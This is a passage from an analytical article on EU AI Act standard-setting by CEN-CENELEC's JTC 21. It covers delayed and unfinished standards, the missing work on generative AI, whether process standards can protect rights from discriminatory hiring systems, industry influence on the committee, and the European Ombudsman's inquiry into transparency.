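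A delay of 12 to 16 months is longer than "a few more months", but it is not the open-ended suspension that Zenner and Hallensleben opposed. They objected to a significant delay only if it came "without a compelling rationale", and the state of the standards was a fairly compelling one. Hallensleben seems to have expected a postponement. His slides in May 2025 gave August 2026 as the date for the high-risk rules, and by November he had added a question mark to that date.

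### What is finished?

As of early December 2026, EN 18286, on quality management, appears to be the only AI Act standard that CEN and CENELEC have published and the Commission has cited. Its Enquiry had ended by 27 January 2026. It is unclear whether the national bodies then held a Formal Vote.

JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026, but this number is misleading, since it includes items such as competence requirements for AI ethicists. These drafts for the AI Act were still in development:

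- risk management (prEN 18228)
- logging, transparency and human oversight (the three parts of prEN 18229)
- accuracy of computer vision systems (prEN 18281)
- cybersecurity (prEN 18282)
- bias (prEN 18283)
- quality and governance of datasets (prEN 18284)
- conformity assessment (prEN 18285)

EN 18286 sets out how a company should organise its work, but companies are still waiting to learn how accurate a system must be and how to test it for bias. When the standard came out, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerated in saying that it "changes everything".

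The postponement may still leave companies little time to apply the logging standard. The iTeh Standards entry lists it for publication on 30 May 2027. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If citing the logging standard took as long after publication, companies would have about three months to apply it before the rules start on 2 December 2027. The Commission's order also expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may need to extend or replace it again.

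### Would the Commission's reform help?

In October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules for European standard-setting in general. It wants to cut the average development time from six years to four by setting clearer deadlines and letting other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. Companies could sometimes use interim results to support their claim that a product complies. The proposal would also clarify when the EU can use "common specifications", a back-up for when standards are not ready.

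The proposal would also strengthen standards bodies' duties to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and would let everyone read standards developed under EU law for free. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it.

Clearer deadlines would have done little for JTC 21, because its deadlines were already clear. Even the new four-year average is about twice as long as the Commission originally gave the committee, and longer than EN 18286 took. Interim results and common specifications could have helped more, because companies would have had something official to work with while the experts were still debating. But common specifications would also let the Commission bypass the consensus that Hallensleben considers half of the committee's job.

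### The gap in generative AI

The request has another gap that more time will not fill. Hallensleben noted in his 2025 paper that JTC 21 had no project on the problems specific to generative AI, partly because the first draft of the request predated the Act's rules on generative AI.

That explains the original order better than its replacement. When the Commission rewrote the order in June 2025, it updated the requirements to match the final Act but deliberately kept the same ten items. In the July 2026 data sheet, none of the main JTC 21 projects has generative AI in its title. The international committee on AI was working on one document about the risks of generative AI systems and another about the quality of their output.

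Hallensleben had expected the Commission to issue a separate request for general-purpose models in the second half of 2025, but it did not. By November, his slides no longer included the prediction. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had still not issued a request by October 2026 and was pointing developers to the Code instead.

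## Can these standards protect fundamental rights, and who shapes them?

The standards can help people detect and prove discrimination, but they cannot settle whether an AI system has treated a particular person lawfully. Hallensleben acknowledged part of this problem in a comment quoted in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The report says that standards bodies tend to focus more on a process than on a specific outcome. Hallensleben said this can be "unsatisfactory" because it "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder".

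The Observatory went further, warning that a system can carry the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules, and still discriminate. Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* attributed this warning to Hallensleben, but the words are the Observatory's. Hallensleben made a narrower point about enforcement.

He drew a similar distinction when discussing ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard that the Commission rejected for the AI Act. He told the Observatory that the standard deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act deals with products.

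### A hiring system that follows every step

A standard on bias might require a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to record where its training data came from, check that the data represent different groups, measure differences in the results, try to reduce them, and document its decisions. The company could do all of this and still sell software that shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, so that a woman's chance is only two-thirds of a man's. It would know about the gap, have tried a remedy that barely helped, and have written down why it went ahead.

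If the standard sets no limit on the gap, the company has complied. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who has long taken part in standard-setting, told the Observatory that a company can "tick all the boxes" while the harm remains. Enforcement is then harder because the authorities must disprove conformity, and the company can show them a complete file.

No single limit on the gap between men's and women's selection rates would suit every job. If women's rate had to be at least 80% of men's, for example, the software would fail. But suppose the employer needs lorry drivers, and 400 of the men and 300 of the women hold a lorry licence. A system that shortlisted exactly the licence holders would make no mistakes, yet it would also fail, because the women's rate would be 75% of the men's. If the employer demanded the same licence for an office job, the same figures could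 be evidence of unlawful discrimination. EU equality law allows a neutral rule that puts women at a disadvantage only if the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

### Can a technical standard deal with rights?

The main argument against using standards to protect rights concerns who should decide how much risk is acceptable. The AI Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but does not say how much risk that is. According to the Observatory, such questions normally belong to legislators or, when someone alleges a violation, to judges. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) asked how anyone can "technically translate human rights into standards".

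Harmonised standards previously dealt with matters such as whether a toy catches fire. A laboratory can test a sample, and the result should hold for every toy made the same way. Whether a hiring system discriminates also depends on the job, the applicants and the employer's reasons. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a September 2025 letter to the Commission's president, the European Ombudsman wrote that the drafters face both technical choices and "broader discretionary choices" about the right level of protection.

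The reply is that a standard can be useful without settling these questions. It can require companies to test for differences between groups, keep logs, control known risks and let a human overrule the system. Rejected applicants rarely know how the system treated everyone else, so these records may be the only good evidence they can get. Giorgi agrees that standards should benefit rights, and she asks practical questions about who gets the data, whether there is a report and who reads it. She also accepts that a law containing every technical detail would be even more complex. Because the presumption of conformity covers only requirements of the AI Act, a company that follows the standard can still lose a discrimination case under equality law.

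The European Commission has tried to steer the standards towards outcomes. It told the Ombudsman that, under its checklist, standards should set requirements for a product's design and properties rather than for the company's competence or resources. This approach has barely been tested so far, because the only standard the Commission has cited is on quality management, which is about how a company works. The draft on bias will be a better test. If it sets limits, its drafters will have made a decision about rights, but if it only lists steps, Hallensleben's objection will apply to his own committee's work.

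One possible compromise follows the VCIO label, Hallensleben's earlier attempt to measure values, which separated measuring a system from deciding what is good enough. He considered that decision political. A standard could likewise define how to measure a gap in selection rates, while public authorities set the limit for each use. But the Act sets no such limits, so for now the drafters or the companies themselves decide.

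### Two grounds of legitimacy

If experts have to make such choices, it matters who they are. Hallensleben writes in his 2025 paper that standardisation "is not democratic", even though it involves voting. Standards get their legitimacy from consensus and from including everyone they affect, whereas laws get it from democratic institutions.

Consensus means little without inclusion, because people with similar interests can easily agree at the expense of those who are absent. Hallensleben admits that standards work is less inclusive in practice than in theory. Large companies employ some experts to work on standards full time, while experts from universities and civil society often have to fit the work around other duties and may struggle to pay for travel. The full-time experts also know the complicated procedures better and "therefore find it easier to advance the agenda of their employer".

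Hallensleben repeated part of this admission to the Observatory, saying that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". One person from a non-profit told the Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to documents.

The EU funds four of the weaker participants, which represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests, but they have no vote. ETUC, the workers' organisation, gets an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, not just those on AI. ANEC, the consumers' organisation, gets €1.37 million.

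### Who sits on the committee?

The Observatory found 143 people who appeared to be involved in JTC 21:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| None of these groups | 29 | 20% |

People from corporations and consultancies make up 55% of those the researchers identified as JTC21 members. The researchers found most of them by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They added others whom colleagues had mentioned in posts, and a few from sources such as conference profiles. They could not confirm every membership.

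The count therefore leaves out anyone whose committee work nobody has mentioned online. The Commission said at the time that more than 200 experts had registered, so the Observatory missed at least a quarter of them. The Observatory saw no reason to assume that some people were more likely than others to report their membership. However, consultants have an obvious reason to report theirs, because a seat on the committee may attract clients.

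More than half of the 54 corporate representatives came from European companies. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, came from American companies, the same number as civil society had. The figures therefore do not show that large American technology companies had a majority. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list, Amazon had two, and Google had at least one.

But a headcount can also understate a company's influence. Consultants do not have to say publicly who pays them, and speakers at meetings give only their name and country. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. An officer on a national committee said that about twenty people follow the work in practice and at most five write the standards.

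The European Commission's accounts of who takes part conflict. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledges that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and defends this on the grounds that standards are highly technical. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025.

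Part of the difference may come from the word "independents", which could include self-employed consultants. The results are on an internal CEN-CENELEC platform, so outsiders cannot check how many experts answered or how they described themselves. Neither set of figures is good enough to show who has the majority.

The evidence on the national committees is better, because some publish their members, and more important, because the national bodies hold the votes. Kroet puts the share of corporate interests at 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. Multinationals can join the national body in each country where they have a branch, and the Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. The rules require delegation leaders to present the position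 agreed at home, but a company can influence that position before the delegation leaves.

### Attempts to reopen the AI Act

Hallensleben told the Observatory that global players would like European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones. He also said that many stakeholders prefer best practice to "enforceable requirements", but did not say which ones.

American technology companies pushed hard for the EU to use ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, according to an anonymous expert who worked on both the international and the European standards. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and also edited the European project. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of the European project by more than a year, the Observatory reported.

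The expert also objected to the international definition of risk, which would have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against their own opportunities and profits. If the committee had adopted this definition, companies could have followed the standard while applying a weaker test than legislators intended. The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote its own. The companies' influence delayed the work, but they did not get the result they reportedly wanted.

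In his slides of autumn 2025, Hallensleben listed "Attempts to re-negotiate the AI Act through standards" among the committee's challenges. He also complained that some stakeholders, whom he did not name, put their own interests above the need to compromise and agree on time. Companies could use a standard to soften a requirement, but a campaign group could equally try to add a protection it had failed to get into the Act. The divisions he lists do not all set industry against civil society, so the slides should not be read as an accusation against industry in particular.

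His proposed remedies rely largely on the Commission's guidance during drafting and its assessment of the finished standards. These can stop a standard from contradicting the Act. They are less useful where the Act is vague, because a participant can promote a favourable reading without contradicting the text.

### The missing engineers

Hallensleben has also made nearly the opposite complaint, that some technology companies take too little interest in standards. In his 2025 paper, he says that most of the experts needed for standards on generative AI work for large companies such as OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic and Meta. These companies were too focused on competition to make standards work a priority for their engineers.

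Both complaints can be true, even of the same company. Google had people in JTC 21, but a specialist in standards policy does not necessarily build language models. A company can therefore defend its interests well while contributing little of the technical knowledge the committee needs.

The complaint dates from late 2024 and concerns generative AI. JTC 21 had no project on generative AI at the time, so the engineers had little reason to attend. Their absence could matter more if the Commission ever requests standards for general-purpose models.

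### What protects the process?

JTC 21 set up its inclusiveness group in January 2023, after a joint initiative by ETUC and Small Business Standards. An ETUC representative has chaired it from the start, and an ANEC representative later became co-chair. The group meets monthly and publishes a newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN-CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. It has also proposed ways to make the committee more inclusive, but the proposals are on the same internal platform as the questionnaire results.

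The group can point out who is missing but cannot give them a vote. Its newsletter is also a limited source of information. In November 2025, ETUC told readers that all current projects were confidential and referred them to their national standards bodies for details.

The Observatory's interviews suggest that participation makes a difference. The few civil society representatives and independent experts said they were very active in the working groups and were improving the protection of fundamental rights. Camille Dornier, who had followed the work for the consumer organisation BEUC, was more cautious and wanted to see whether their contributions would remain after the votes. The October 2025 decision to hand six drafts to a small group has made this harder to predict.

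The other main safeguard is the Commission. Its observers can warn the drafters early that a standard will fail the final assessment. The Commission also decided not to use the consultancy EY to assess the AI standards, although it had used EY for earlier standards. EY works for several companies in the industry and has staff in JTC 21, so the decision removed a clear conflict of interest.

The Commission can refuse a standard, as the rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 showed. But when the standards are already late, refusing one makes companies wait even longer for a presumption of conformity. The Commission could write its own "common specifications" instead, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so unless the finished standards proved inadequate.

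### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests. It proposed modelling these changes on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September (case 1974/2025/MIK). The Commission had told the Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how CEN and CENELEC produced them. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with recent judgments. The EU's Court of Justice said in 2016 that the Commission must subject the work to "detailed monitoring", and ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest requires access to them.

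In its reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and assess the results, but it resisted most of the Observatory's demands. It argued that a standard has no legal effect until it is finished and the Commission cites it, so the 2024 judgment does not apply to drafts or minutes. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their national members. Finally, it said the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude companies that provide AI systems, whose expertise it said the committee needs.

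The last point is a good reason not to copy those rules in full, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, since a company's engineer can declare an employer and still take part. The Commission addressed disclosure separately and said only that the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model would have to be assessed.

The existing confidentiality rule is also narrower than some participants believe. As the Commission quotes it, the rule protects people's identity and affiliation when someone uses information from outside the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. One participant, however, told the Observatory that it prevented any discussion of who was on the committee.

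Hallensleben has supported somewhat more openness than usual. In autumn 2024 he published an overview of the committee's projects and their progress, saying the intense public interest justified "extra transparency". The overview showed which standards were under way and how much they resembled international ones, but not who was writing them.

The European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, welcomes the Commission's explanation of its monitoring and its efforts on inclusion. The Ombudsman, Anjinho, still had questions about agendas, minutes and membership. The court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to these, so she asked for a meeting to discuss what the Commission could legally demand of the standards bodies.

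Anjinho issued her decision on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. Her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

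The finding clears the Commission of maladministration, but it does not establish that JTC 21 has a fair balance of interests. The inquiry covered the Commission's conduct, not that of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, but a change in the law could go further. The Commission's October 2026 proposal offers an opportunity for this because it would replace Regulation 1025/2012, which contains the standards bodies' current duties on transparency and participation.
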